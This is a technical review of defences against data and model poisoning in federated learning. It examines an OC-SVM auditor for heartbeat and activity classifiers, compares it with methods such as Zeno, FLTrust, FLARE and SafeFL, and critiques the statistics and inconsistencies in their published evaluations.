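The server made the right decision every time, and would have done so with any $\alpha$ from about 0.7 to 3.2 for heartbeats and from about 0.4 to 6.1 for activities. There is no sign that the researchers tuned $\alpha$ to get a perfect score.

Label swapping came closest to escaping detection. The attacker swapped labels among two of the five heartbeat classes and ten of the fourteen activities. Raza and colleagues suggest that the poisoned rate roughly indicates how much of a client's data is poisoned, and the results for this attack are roughly consistent with that. If the held-out data has equal numbers of each class, the swap affects 40% of the heartbeats. If the auditor flags all of these and its usual 15% of the rest, the rate is $40 + 0.15 \times 60 = 49\%$, close to the reported 47.7%. The same calculation for activities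 gives 77%, against a reported 81.2%.

The interpretation fails for other attacks. A client that flips the signs of its parameters has no poisoned data, yet its rate was 100%. The rate is better understood as the share of reference inputs on which the client's model behaves unusually.

This also gives an idea of how large a swap has to be before the server notices it. If the swapped classes make up a share $x$ of the held-out heartbeats, the rate exceeds the threshold only if

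$$x + 0.15\,(1 - x) > 0.25$$

which requires $x$ to be above about 12%. A swap between two rarer classes would stay under the threshold even if the auditor flagged every affected heartbeat.

### Why honest clients' rates differ

Honest clients' rates ranged from about 10% to 24%. Part of any such spread comes from chance, because a different set of held-out inputs would give a slightly different rate. For a true rate $p$ and $z$ independent audit samples, the standard error is

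$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{z}}$$

With a rate of 15% and 5,000 samples, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points. Heartbeats from one person resemble each other, so 5,000 of them may carry only as much information as perhaps 500 independent ones. Even then, the standard error would be 1.6 points. All clients get the same held-out inputs, so an unlucky selection would tend to raise all their rates together. The difference between 10.0% and 23.5% in a single round therefore reflects a real difference between the two honest clients' models.

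Honest clients' rates varied more in the rounds with data poisoning than in those with model poisoning, which is hard to explain. For heartbeats, the rates ranged from 10.2% to 22.1% with data poisoning and from 9.7% to 11.7% with model poisoning. For activities, the ranges were 10.0% to 23.5% and 19.5% to 20.3%. An honest client trains the same way whatever the attacker does, and the server rejected every poisoned update, so no damage should have carried over to later rounds. Perhaps the researchers divided the data differently for the two sets of tests, but they don't mention it in the preprint.

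The wider spread is more useful for judging the threshold. The eight honest heartbeat rates from the data-poisoning rounds have a mean of 15.9% and a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the 25% threshold is about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. If honest rates follow a bell curve, about 2% of them would exceed the threshold, or nearly 5% after allowing for the mean and spread being estimated from only eight values. A federation with 100 honest clients would then lose between two and five honest updates per round. This estimate is rough because all eight values come from the same two clients, but it suggests that a method that rejects no honest updates in a test with two honest clients could still regularly reject them in a larger federation.

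### Effect on the global model

The preprint shows the global model's accuracy only as charts, but Raza's thesis prints the numbers. With the detector, accuracy was 87% to 88% for heartbeats and 90% for activities. Without it, the server averaged all three updates, with these results:

| Attack | Heartbeats | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | 26% | 26% |
| Label flipping with feature noise | 37% | 23% |
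| Label swapping | 43% | 45% |
| Feature noise | 76% | 62% |
| Sign flipping | 18% | 14% |
| Same-value parameters | 7% | 12% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 67% | 71% |
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 17% |

All of the attacks did visible damage, but the poisoned rate is a poor guide to how much damage an update would do. For heartbeats, feature noise had a poisoned rate of 100% and lowered accuracy by 11 points, while label swapping had a rate of 47.7% and lowered accuracy by 44 points. A threshold on the poisoned rate limits how unusual an accepted model can be, but not necessarily how much harm it can do.

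Plain averaging is also a very weak baseline, because a single client can control the result. The coordinate-wise median would have been a more informative comparison. With two honest clients out of three, it keeps every parameter within the range of the two honest clients' values, so it might have stopped several of these attacks without a reference dataset.

A simple accuracy test on the reference dataset would have been another useful comparison. The undefended global model's accuracy was below 50% in most cases, even though it was an average of two honest models and only one poisoned one. The poisoned model alone was probably at least as inaccurate, and a server with labelled reference data could have noticed this. Raza and colleagues argue that accuracy alone is an unreliable sign of poisoning. They are sometimes right, but none of their experiments includes an attack that the auditor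 catches and an accuracy test would miss.

### How much 48 correct decisions can prove

Eight attacks on each of two tasks give 16 decisions about attackers and 32 about honest clients, all of them correct. Suppose the detector misses a share $q$ of attackers and the decisions are independent. The probability of catching all 16 attackers is then $(1-q)^{16}$, which is 5% when $q$ is 17%. At 95% confidence, the miss rate could therefore be as high as 17%. The same calculation for the 32 decisions about honest clients gives an upper limit of 9% on the false-positive rate.

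These limits are too optimistic, because the decisions are not independent. The tests involved two honest clients per task, and the same auditor and reference model judged each of them eight times. Counting each honest client once leaves four observations instead of 32 and raises the upper limit on false positives to 53%.

The figure for attackers would be a limit on missed attacks in general only if the eight attacks were a random sample of what attackers do. Repeating the sign-flipping test a thousand times would narrow the statistical uncertainty about sign flipping, but it would not show whether the detector catches backdoors. In his thesis, Raza lists backdoors and attacks designed to evade this detector among the more advanced attacks left for future work.

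The tests also never included more than one attacker. Raza and colleagues write that the method can in principle detect any number of attackers, especially if they do not collude. The design supports this, since the server judges each client separately. But the experiments all had an honest majority, so they provide no direct evidence that the detector works without one, which is its main advantage.

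### No direct comparison with other defences

Raza and colleagues tested no other defence in their experiments, although they write in the abstract that the experiments validated the detector's performance over other leading methods. They compare it with fifteen earlier methods only in a table, which lists the kinds of attack each method covers, the number of attackers it tolerates, the data distributions it suits and its time complexity. Their own method has the lowest listed time complexity, $O(K)$ for $K$ clients. The table gives accuracy only as "High" or "Medium".

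Parts of the table are unreliable. One row cites Yin and colleagues' paper on the median and the trimmed mean but describes a performance-based method that needs only one honest client. According to the preprint's text, rules like the median and the trimmed mean require an upper limit on attackers or knowledge of their number. The reference numbers probably shifted during revision.

*Mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning through deep one-class classification* (2025) reports a more demanding test of a later one-class defence, comparing it with five robust methods on three image datasets. The experiments included targeted, untargeted and adaptive attacks, as well as trusted data that was similar to the clients' data but came from a different dataset. The results do not carry over to the OC-SVM auditor, which is a different model, but a similar experiment would resolve much of what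 is unknown about it.

### Common faults in testing defences

Weak tests are common in this field. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and identified six faults in how researchers evaluate these defences. The tests by Raza and colleagues avoid some of these faults but have others.

| Fault | How common among the 50 papers | The heartbeat and activity tests |
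|---|---|---|
| Dataset too easy to damage | About 30% use only MNIST | Avoided: the attacks did real damage |
| Clients with uniform data | About 50% | Partly avoided: mildly uneven data |
| Slow-converging training | About 40% | Avoided: one round is enough |
| No large federation of devices | 76% | Present: three clients |
| Simple attacks only | About 40% | Present |
| No separate results for each client | 96% | Present |

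Khan and colleagues re-ran three defences to find out how much these faults matter. With 20% of clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than 1 point of accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST but up to 50 points on the photographs of CIFAR-10. A researcher who tested only on MNIST could easily credit the defence when accuracy held up because the task was easy. The heartbeat and activity tests don't have this problem, since accuracy without the detector fell as low as 7%.

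Uneven data had a large effect too. On a set of clothing images, making the clients' data more uneven lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack and from 80% to 59% under attack. Khan and colleagues explain that uneven data spreads honest updates further apart, which makes a poisoned one harder to distinguish from them. Removing 40% to 50% of one class from each honest client makes the data only mildly uneven. The random division of the heartbeat data may also have given different clients beats from the same person, whereas two real hospitals would mostly have different patients. The reference data seems to have come from the same collections as the clients' data, a closer match than most federations could expect.

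A test is better if its algorithm converges quickly, because a slow algorithm exaggerates the attacker's power. In one comparison on MNIST, an attack on a slow algorithm lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. With FedAvg, which needed only 50 rounds, accuracy fell from 98% to 96%. But a single round is too short to reveal some problems. If a detector misses 5% of poisoned updates, it will usually look perfect in a one-round test, while an attacker who sends one poisoned update every round would get about five into the average over 100 rounds.

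The small number of clients is reasonable for hospitals, but we can learn little about phones from such small tests. Khan and colleagues simulated a federation with more than 340,000 users of a question-and-answer site, and a strong attack had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of the clients were malicious. In such a federation, false positives could easily do more harm than the attackers. Khan and colleagues also consider FLDetector unsuitable for federations of this kind because each client takes part too rarely to build up a history, but this objection does not apply to the auditor.

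The choice of attacks is the most serious weakness. Khan and colleagues name label flipping, sign flipping and random Gaussian updates as examples of attacks too simple to show that a defence is robust, and most of the eight attacks belong to these types or are close relatives. Stronger attacks begin with an estimate of what honest clients will send. One of them, Dyn-Opt, computes the average honest update $\nabla^b$ and sends

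$$\nabla^b + \gamma w$$

where $w$ is a harmful direction and $\gamma$ is the largest step that still gets past the defence. On the clothing images with the most uneven data, this attack brought the trimmed mean's accuracy down to 51%, compared with 59% for a strong attack that does not adjust itself to the data in this way.

Attackers could in principle do the same to the auditor by looking for the largest $\gamma$ that keeps their poisoned rate just below 25%. Raza and colleagues assume in their threat model that attackers know the auditor and can use its decisions to adapt, but none of the attacks they tested uses that knowledge.

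The results also lack a breakdown by class or by client. Khan and colleagues recommend both because overall accuracy can hide a failure on one class or client. If 2% of heartbeats belong to a rare class and the server rejects updates from the only hospital that has many of them, the global model could stop recognising that class while its overall accuracy falls by no more than 2 percentage points.

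### Publication and code

Raza and colleagues first posted the preprint in July 2022 and last revised it in March 2025, with a note that they would update it again soon. Raza's 2023 thesis lists it as submitted to the journal *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*, but no journal version seems to have followed. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists only the preprint, under its earlier title, *Detection of Poisoning Attacks with Anomaly Detection in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (2022).

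Nobody appears to have published an independent replication, and the code is still unreleased. Anyone repeating the tests would have to guess the auditor's unpublished settings, the strength of the noise and sign-flipping attacks, and exactly how the data was divided between the clients and the reference dataset. Each of these could change the poisoned rates, and the closest honest client was only 2.9 points below the threshold.

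## Other detectors that use data held by the server

The OC-SVM auditor is one of several methods that use data on the server to judge clients. Other methods measure how an update changes the loss, which direction it points in, or how a client's model responds to artificial inputs. The choice affects how much data the server needs and how many attackers the method can withstand. Some of these methods also assume that most clients are honest, an assumption that trusted data should make unnecessary.

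### Loss on trusted examples

The simplest use of trusted data is to try out an update and see whether the model improves. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, built a ranking on this idea. Their clients send gradients, and the server waits for all of them before it draws a few labelled examples. It then gives each gradient $u$ a score:

$$\text{Score}(u) = f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho \lVert u \rVert^2$$

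Here $x$ is the global model's current parameters, $\gamma$ is the step size, $f_r$ is the average loss on the drawn examples and $\rho$ is a small constant. The first two terms give the fall in loss if the server updates the model with this gradient alone. The last term penalises large gradients, because a small bad gradient does little harm and gradients from honest clients can easily cancel it.

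Suppose the model has one parameter, currently 1, and the loss is its square. Let $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.0005$. An honest client sends a gradient of 2, which moves the parameter to 0.8 and lowers the loss from 1 to 0.64, so the score is 0.358. An attacker who reverses the gradient moves the parameter to 1.2 and scores −0.442. Another attacker sends a gradient of 20, which has the right direction but moves the parameter to −1. The loss stays at 1, and the penalty brings the score to −0.2.

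Attackers cannot tailor their gradients to examples that the server draws after the gradients are sent. If the server keeps its pool of examples private, this partly answers Raza and colleagues' objection that a client can train on known test samples.

The server drops the $b$ gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest. Xie and colleagues proved that this works with as few as one honest client, so Zeno does not need an honest majority. But $b$ must be at least the number of attackers, $q$, and setting it too high has a cost. For $m$ clients, the bound on the error includes a term proportional to

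$$\frac{(b-q+1)(m-q)}{(m-b)^2}\,V$$

where $V$ is the variance of honest gradients. With 20 clients and 8 attackers, the factor in front of $V$ is 0.08 for $b = 8$, 0.94 for $b = 12$ and 144 for $b = 19$. An operator who doesn't know the number of attackers can play safe by keeping only one gradient, but the guarantee then becomes very weak.

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 8 or 12 of them faulty, and drew only four examples per round. When 12 clients reversed their gradients, Zeno was the only method that kept the model from diverging. With 8 faulty clients, plain averaging also did well. The reversed gradients were no larger than the honest ones, so the average still kept about $(12 - 8)/20 = 20\%$ of the honest gradient and pointed in the right direction.

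Four examples are enough to detect a reversed gradient but may be too few to detect a subtler attack. If a class makes up 2% of the data, 92% of batches of four contain no example of it, and with those batches the server cannot notice that a client has swapped the class's label. The auditor avoids this problem by running thousands of inputs through each model.

The guarantee also requires the server's examples to represent the overall training data. Xie and colleagues' analysis covers clients with different data, but in that case they assume the server holds the entire training dataset. This assumption suits volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out pieces of its own dataset. In federated learning the clients keep their data, so the server's examples may not be representative.

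### The direction of an update

In FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues designed, the server behaves like an extra client. In every round it trains the current global model on a small clean root dataset, which gives it an update of its own, $g_0$. It then assigns each client's update $g_i$ a trust score:

$$TS_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

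The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, and 0 or less if the angle is 90 degrees or more, in which case the client has no influence. The server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages the results, weighted by trust score:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is $(2, 0)$. Two honest clients send $(4, 3)$ and $(4, -3)$, and two attackers send $(-50, 0)$ and $(30, 40)$.

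| Client | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $(4, 3)$ | 0.8 | $(1.6, 1.2)$ |
| Honest | $(4, -3)$ | 0.8 | $(1.6, -1.2)$ |
| Attacker | $(-50, 0)$ | 0 | No influence |
| Attacker | $(30, 40)$ | 0.6 | $(1.2, 1.6)$ |

The attackers dominate the plain average, which is $(-3, 10)$. FLTrust returns about $(1.49, 0.44)$, compared with $(1.6, 0)$ from the honest clients alone. The attacker who chose a plausible direction still gets 27% of the weight.

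The design does not require an honest majority. Every update with any influence lies within 90 degrees of $g_0$, so their weighted average does too, however many attackers there are. Attackers can slow or divert the training, but they cannot make the combined update point against $g_0$ in any round. Because the server computes $g_0$ from the current global model, it also avoids the mismatch that arises when the global model moves away from a fixed reference model. If an earlier attack has damaged the global model, $g_0$ will usually point towards repairing it, since the server trains on clean data.

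Cao and colleagues used 100 root examples by default, and a larger root dataset helped only slightly. They argue that 100 is few enough for operators to collect by hand, and note that Google had employees type on its keyboard to create such a dataset. But 100 examples are not enough to train a good model. On unevenly divided MNIST digits, training on the root dataset alone gave an error of 21%, compared with 5% when honest clients contributed.

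The default tests had 20% malicious clients and drew the root dataset from the same distribution as the overall training data. The errors on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | No attack | Trim attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 16% | 81% | 90% |
| Krum | 54% | 51% | 58% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 72% | 69% |
| Median | 25% | 75% | 82% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 20% | 20% |

The Trim attack optimises malicious updates against the trimmed mean and the median. The adaptive attack optimises them against FLTrust, and its attackers know the server's update and every honest update. Krum and the trimmed mean had an advantage in the comparison because they were given the true number of attackers.

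When negative trust scores were not clipped to zero, the error on unevenly divided MNIST was at least 90% under every attack. One likely reason is that the combined update is divided by the sum of the scores. Negative scores can cancel positive ones, which brings the sum close to zero and makes the update very large. Including the server's own update in the average, with a trust score of 1, raised the error under the adaptive attack from 6% to 94%.

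Under the adaptive attack, FLTrust kept its error close to that of averaging without an attack. It did so with up to 60% malicious clients on CIFAR-10 and clothing images, and up to 40% on smartphone activity data. For unevenly divided MNIST, the paper gives "up to 90%" in one passage and "over 40%" in another, so the limit is unclear.

Cao and colleagues also proved that FLTrust's final error is bounded for any number of malicious clients. The bound is proportional to approximately

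$$\sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{2\,d\,\log 6}{|D_0|}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $|D_0|$ the number of root examples and $\sigma_1$ a measure of how much gradients vary. With 100 root examples, this is about $11\sigma_1$ for their linear activity classifier, which has 3,372 parameters if each class has a bias term, and $189\sigma_1$ for a network with a million. Halving it takes four times as many examples. The proof further assumes a strongly convex loss and identically distributed data, so the experiments are better evidence for neural networks than the theorem is.

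### Internal activations

Several detectors resemble Raza and colleagues' more closely because they examine what happens inside a client's network. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *FLARE*, use the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. The server runs a small auxiliary dataset through every client's model and compares the recordings of each pair of clients by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

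$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are random recordings from one client's model, $b$ and $b'$ are random recordings from the other's, and $k$ is a kernel such as the Gaussian one in the OC-SVM. If the two sets of recordings follow the same distribution, the three terms cancel and the discrepancy is zero. Clients whose models resemble many others get high trust scores and more weight in the average.

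FLARE therefore uses the server's data only as test inputs, and the clients' models still define what counts as normal. As with the clustering defences, the honest models would look unusual if most of the models were poisoned in similar ways.

MMD also ignores which input produced which recorded response. Suppose one model responds with 0 to normal heartbeats and 1 to abnormal ones, while another does the opposite. If the auxiliary data has equal numbers of normal and abnormal heartbeats, the two models produce the same collection of responses, so their discrepancy is zero. Comparing the responses one class at a time would reveal the reversal. The auditor's samples include the input and the probability of its true class, so they contain the information needed to detect the reversal.

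FedCAM (2024) analyses activation maps with a conditional variational autoencoder, which takes a condition, such as a class label, as an additional input. It can therefore learn that a pattern is normal for one class and abnormal for another. An OC-SVM gets similar context from the input readings in the audit sample, but has to separate them from more than a thousand activations.

LayerCAM-AE (2024) turns the activations into a heat map of the parts of the input that support a class. At each position, LayerCAM multiplies the activation of every channel $A_k$ by the gradient of the class score $y^c$, ignores negative gradients and adds up the results:

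$$M^c = \operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_k}\right) A_k\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The server then uses an autoencoder to look for unusual heat maps, and flags a client only if its maps remain suspicious over several rounds.

Adding up the channels removes the dependence on their order, which is a weakness of the auditor's raw activations. In the earlier example with two channels, the reference model had activations of 4 and 1 and weights of 2 and −1, so its heat map has a value of $2 \times 4 = 8$. The honest client with the same filters in the opposite order also gets 8. An attacker who keeps the reference model's filters but changes the weights to −2 and 1 gets $1 \times 1 = 1$. Comparing heat maps therefore flags the attacker and not the honest client, whereas comparing raw activations by distance would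 do the reverse. However, a sum hides changes that cancel across channels.

### Noise in place of real inputs

Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, remove the need for a test dataset. Their server feeds random noise through each client's model, records the activations layer by layer, and uses an autoencoder to find abnormal responses. They justify this by considering the average activations $\phi(W)$ that a model with parameters $W$ produces on noise. If a client changes the parameters by a small amount $\Delta W$, then

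$$\lVert \phi(W + \Delta W) - \phi(W)\rVert^2 \approx \Delta W^{\top} J^{\top} J\, \Delta W$$

where $J$ contains the sensitivity of each activation to each parameter. Activations therefore weight parameter changes by their effect on the network. If one parameter has a sensitivity of 2 and another of 0.1, changing either by 1 is equally visible in the parameters, but the squared change in the activation is 4 in one case and 0.01 in the other.

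The method can miss any change for which $J\,\Delta W$ is zero, because the same formula shows that such a change leaves the average activations at least approximately the same. For example, if the recordings stop at the last hidden layer, a change to the output weights does not affect them. The server also cannot check whether a model gives the right label, because noise has no true class. Hallaji and colleagues assume that attackers know their local model but not how the server combines updates, which excludes attackers who look for changes the method would miss.

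The autoencoder looks for deviations from the global model's behaviour, so the server could treat an attack as normal if it has already entered the global model. Hallaji and colleagues describe the method as effective even with a high proportion of malicious clients, but their formal set-up requires fewer attackers than honest clients.

BackdoorIndicator (2024) uses data chosen to differ from the clients' data. Before sending out the global model, the server trains it on an unrelated "indicator" task. Honest training tends to erase what the model learned from this task, whereas training on a backdoor helps preserve it. The server therefore flags clients whose returned models still do well on the indicator task. This method needs no data resembling the clients', but it tests for backdoors, not for poisoning in general.

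### Checking the clients' data before training

*FedEDAuth* (Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues, 2026) checks clients before training begins. The model detects counterfeit computer chips from images, and the clients are manufacturers, distributors and testing firms. An independent authentication server gives every client the same fixed encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each client sends back the embeddings and labels of its images. The authentication server compares them with those of a trusted reference dataset, and only approved clients may train.

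For each class $c$, the authentication server calculates the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the reference embeddings. To find out how far a client's embedding $x$ lies from that class, it takes the difference $v = x - \mu_c$ and computes

$$D = \sqrt{v^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,v}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in units of the normal variation. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 1 in the first gives a distance of 1, while the same shift in the second gives 10. An embedding is an outlier if its distance exceeds a high percentile of the reference embeddings' distances, such as the 99th. The server combines the share of a client's embeddings that are outliers, the shift in the client's class means, and the results of a search for small, tight clusters, which a hidden trigger might create.

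In a test with 50 clients, Lodge and colleagues detected every poisoned client, and the final model reached 94.17% accuracy. The test used their earlier attack, which had harmed the global model despite the trimmed mean and Krum while using less than 5% of the training data. This made it a harder test than random label flipping.

However, the server checks only what a client chooses to submit. An attacker can send embeddings of clean images, gain approval, and then train on poisoned images or alter its parameters directly. This doesn't work against the auditor, because it runs the model that the client wants to contribute. FedEDAuth is better suited to clients that have corrupted data but follow the protocol. It also requires clients to disclose information about individual examples, which ordinary federated learning does not.

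The reference dataset may have to be larger than Lodge and colleagues suggest. They describe it as an anchor that need not be large, but embeddings from vision transformers commonly have 768 numbers. At that size, the covariance matrix of a class has no inverse with fewer than 769 reference images of that class. With fewer images, the operator would need a simplified or adjusted covariance matrix.

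### Synthetic data from earlier rounds

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* calls it unrealistic for the server to have data that reflects the clients' data. It introduces SafeFL, whose server generates its own examples from the history of the global model:

1. **Collect a history.** In each of the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models with K-means clustering, averages the largest group and stores the resulting global model.
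2. **Generate examples.** The server starts with 100 artificial examples. It repeatedly picks a stored model $w^{\alpha}$, trains it on these examples for $\Delta = 15$ steps, and compares the result $\hat{w}$ with the model stored 15 rounds later. It then adjusts the inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ to bring the two closer together: $\min_{X,Y} \lVert \hat{w} - w^{\alpha+\Delta}\rVert^2$.
3. **Test the clients.** In later rounds, the server calculates each client's loss on the artificial examples. One version, SafeFL-ML, accepts clients whose loss is no higher than the median. The other, SafeFL-CL, groups the losses and accepts the largest group.

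Training on the examples only has to move the model in the same direction as the clients' real data did, so that a poisoned model has a higher loss on them than an honest one. The examples do not have to look like real data. With 25 stored models and a gap of 15 rounds, the server has just ten pairs of models to learn from.

The reliability of SafeFL's artificial data depends on the early rounds. If 60 of 100 clients send similar poisoned models from the start, they form the largest group. The server then stores poisoned models and generates examples that reproduce the poisoned training. Honest models could have a higher loss on these examples than poisoned ones. The later rounds also rely on an honest majority, because both the median and the largest group can come from attackers once they outnumber honest clients. The published tests stop at 40% malicious clients, on the grounds that higher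 shares are impractical.

SafeFL-CL's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of clustering algorithms. It uses K-means for the early rounds and mean-shift, which does not need a preset number of groups, for the losses. Under the Trim attack on CIFAR-10, this combination classified all clients correctly, compared with 79% for mean-shift in both places and 70% for K-means followed by DBSCAN. An operator facing an unknown attack could not run such a comparison to find the best pair.

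### The SafeFL benchmark

The same paper compares SafeFL with ten other defences on five image datasets. There were 100 clients for CIFAR-10, MNIST and STL-10, 300 for FEMNIST and 400 for Tiny-ImageNet. All clients took part in every round, and 30% were malicious unless a test varied the share. The benchmark also includes rounds without any attackers, which measure false positives directly. The share of honest clients that each detector classified correctly, in percent, was:

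| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | FEMNIST | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 57 | 57 | 61 | 65 | 56 |
| FLDetector | 65 | 52 | 63 | 59 | 68 |
| FLTrust | 82 | 77 | 89 | 75 | 83 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 95 | 93 | 97 | 92 | 86 |
| SafeFL-ML | 94 | 96 | 92 | 99 | 95 |
| SafeFL-CL | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 |

FLTrust excluded 11% to 25% of honest clients, and FLAME 35% to 44%. This reduced the global model's accuracy by less than these figures might suggest. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, accuracy was 85% with plain averaging, 84% with SafeFL-CL, 81% with FLTrust and 72% with FLAME.

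The results under attack need more caution, because they contradict the paper's own definitions. It defines the false positive rate (FPR) as the share of honest clients that a detector wrongly calls malicious, and the false negative rate (FNR) as the share of malicious clients that it wrongly calls honest. With 30% malicious clients, overall accuracy must therefore be

$$0.7\,(1 - \text{FPR}) + 0.3\,(1 - \text{FNR})$$

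For FLAME under the Trim attack on CIFAR-10, the paper reports an FPR of 0.09, an FNR of 0.28 and an accuracy of 0.78. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.85, but swapping the two error rates gives 0.78. The mismatch is even clearer in one row for FLDetector, which lists an FPR of 1.00, an FNR of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0.70. With those error rates, the detector would reject every client, honest or malicious, and its accuracy would be 0.30. Accepting every client would give 0.70.

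The experimenters probably treated "honest" as the positive class when they calculated the rates, which would swap the FPR and FNR columns. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* criticises FLTrust for an FPR of 0.49 under one backdoor attack. If the columns are swapped, FLTrust missed 49% of the attackers and rejected 22% of the honest clients. The figures for rounds without attackers are unaffected, because only one kind of error is possible there.

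SafeFL-ML's results have a more serious problem. Its rule accepts clients whose loss is at or below the median, so it rejects half of them in every round, barring ties. Without attackers, its accuracy cannot exceed 50%, yet the table shows 92% to 99%. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, its accuracy can reach at most 80%, when it rejects all 30 attackers and 20 honest clients. The reported figures under the six main attacks range from 87% to 100%. Either the experimenters tested a different rule from the one they describe, or they measured accuracy differently.

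SafeFL-CL has no fixed quota, so its results are at least possible. But they come from the same experiments, and an independent replication would be stronger evidence than the near-perfect scores. A smaller inconsistency is that FLTrust's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the rounds without attackers is 82% in one table and 80% in another.

FLTrust did much worse in the SafeFL benchmark than in the tests by Cao and colleagues, even though Minghong Fang co-wrote both papers. The Scaling attack plants a backdoor and enlarges the malicious updates. Cao and colleagues found that the attack succeeded against FLTrust on at most 3% of the targeted inputs across six datasets. In the benchmark, it succeeded on 45% for CIFAR-10 and 65% for Tiny-ImageNet. The benchmark had 30% malicious clients instead of 20%, but this should not matter much if FLTrust can withstand 40% to 60%. Differences in the root data or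 training settings may explain the rest.

### How the auditor compares

Nobody appears to have tested the OC-SVM auditor against any of these methods, and the SafeFL benchmark does not include it. Comparing accuracy figures from separate papers is a poor substitute for a direct test, as FLTrust's two sets of results show.

Regardless of test settings, the designs differ in whether the treatment of one client depends on the others. In FLARE and SafeFL it does, so attackers can change how an honest client is treated by changing their own updates. Zeno scores each client separately but accepts a fixed number of clients, so whether one passes still depends on the others' scores. FLTrust also computes each client's trust score separately, but the other clients' scores affect its final weight. The auditor measures and classifies each client separately, but it needs a reference dataset that covers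 every class.

| Method | Data the server needs | Attacker count needed | Attacker share tolerated | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-SVM auditor | Reference dataset with examples of every class | None | No limit by design; tested with one attacker among three clients | Audit samples with those of a clean model |
| Zeno | A few representative labelled examples per round | Number to drop, at least the number of attackers | All but one client; tested up to 60% | Loss before and after each update |
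| FLTrust | About 100 clean labelled examples | None | No fixed limit; 40–60% in most adaptive tests | Direction of each update with the server's own |
| FLARE | Small auxiliary dataset | None | Below half | Penultimate-layer activations between clients |
| FedNIA | None; uses random noise | Assumed below half | Below half | Activations with the global model's behaviour |
| FedEDAuth | Trusted reference images, plus embeddings from clients | None | Minority assumed | Clients' data with reference data |
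| SafeFL | None; generates 100 artificial examples | None | Below half; tested up to 40% | Loss on artificial examples between clients |

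## When honest clients look abnormal

The auditor compares every client's model with one reference model, so an honest client can exceed the threshold because its data differs from the reference dataset. Raza and colleagues list their detector as suitable for non-IID data, but they tested it only on mildly non-IID data.

### Kinds of non-IID data

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, tested defences on five kinds of non-IID data. Three of them skew the labels:

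| Kind | How the experimenters divided the data |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet label skew | A random draw sets each client's mix of classes, and some classes may be missing |
| Probability label skew | Each class has its own group of clients, which gets an example of that class with probability 0.3; the other groups share the rest |
| Fixed number of classes | Each client has examples of only two classes |
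| Feature noise | Clients get equal shares, but some clients' examples contain more added noise |
| Quantity skew | Clients have different numbers of examples |

A small dataset can also be missing a class. If 1% of heartbeats belong to some class, a clinic with 200 independent recordings has a $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$ chance of having none of that class.

Feature noise is awkward for the auditor because it is one of the eight attacks in the central tests, yet an honest hospital with worn electrodes could also train on noisy recordings by accident. The attacker's poisoned rate was above 90% on both tasks. Weaker noise would presumably give a lower rate, but without knowing how strong the attacker's noise was, it is unclear how bad an honest hospital's equipment could be before the server rejected its updates.

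### A hospital that never sees one class

Suppose a hospital never treats patients with ventricular ectopic beats, one of the five classes in the heartbeat data. It receives a global model that recognises them and trains it on recordings of the other four classes. With the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, the loss $\ell$ on each of these recordings depends on the missing class's score $z_c$ as follows:

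$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability the model assigns to the missing class. It is always positive, so training keeps pushing the score down, and no example of the class pushes it back up.

In *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe a CIFAR-10 client that had no examples of six of the ten classes. After the client trained the global model on its own data, accuracy on the missing classes fell sharply, in one case almost to zero. Models trained on such data often mistook images of missing classes for the classes the client had most of.

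When the server checks the hospital's model, the audit samples from ventricular beats have the same input readings as before, but the probability of the true class might fall from 0.95 to 0.02, and the activation maps may shift too. The audit samples from the other four classes should look about as normal as before.

If the held-out data has equal numbers of each class, and the auditor flags all the ventricular beats and its usual 15% of the others, the hospital's poisoned rate is

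$$20 + 0.15 \times 80 = 32\%$$

The server rejects the update because its rate is above the 25% threshold. Each further missing class adds 17 percentage points, which gives 49% for two and 66% for three. Even a client that starts from 9.7%, the lowest rate of any honest client in the published heartbeat tests, reaches 27.8% with one missing class.

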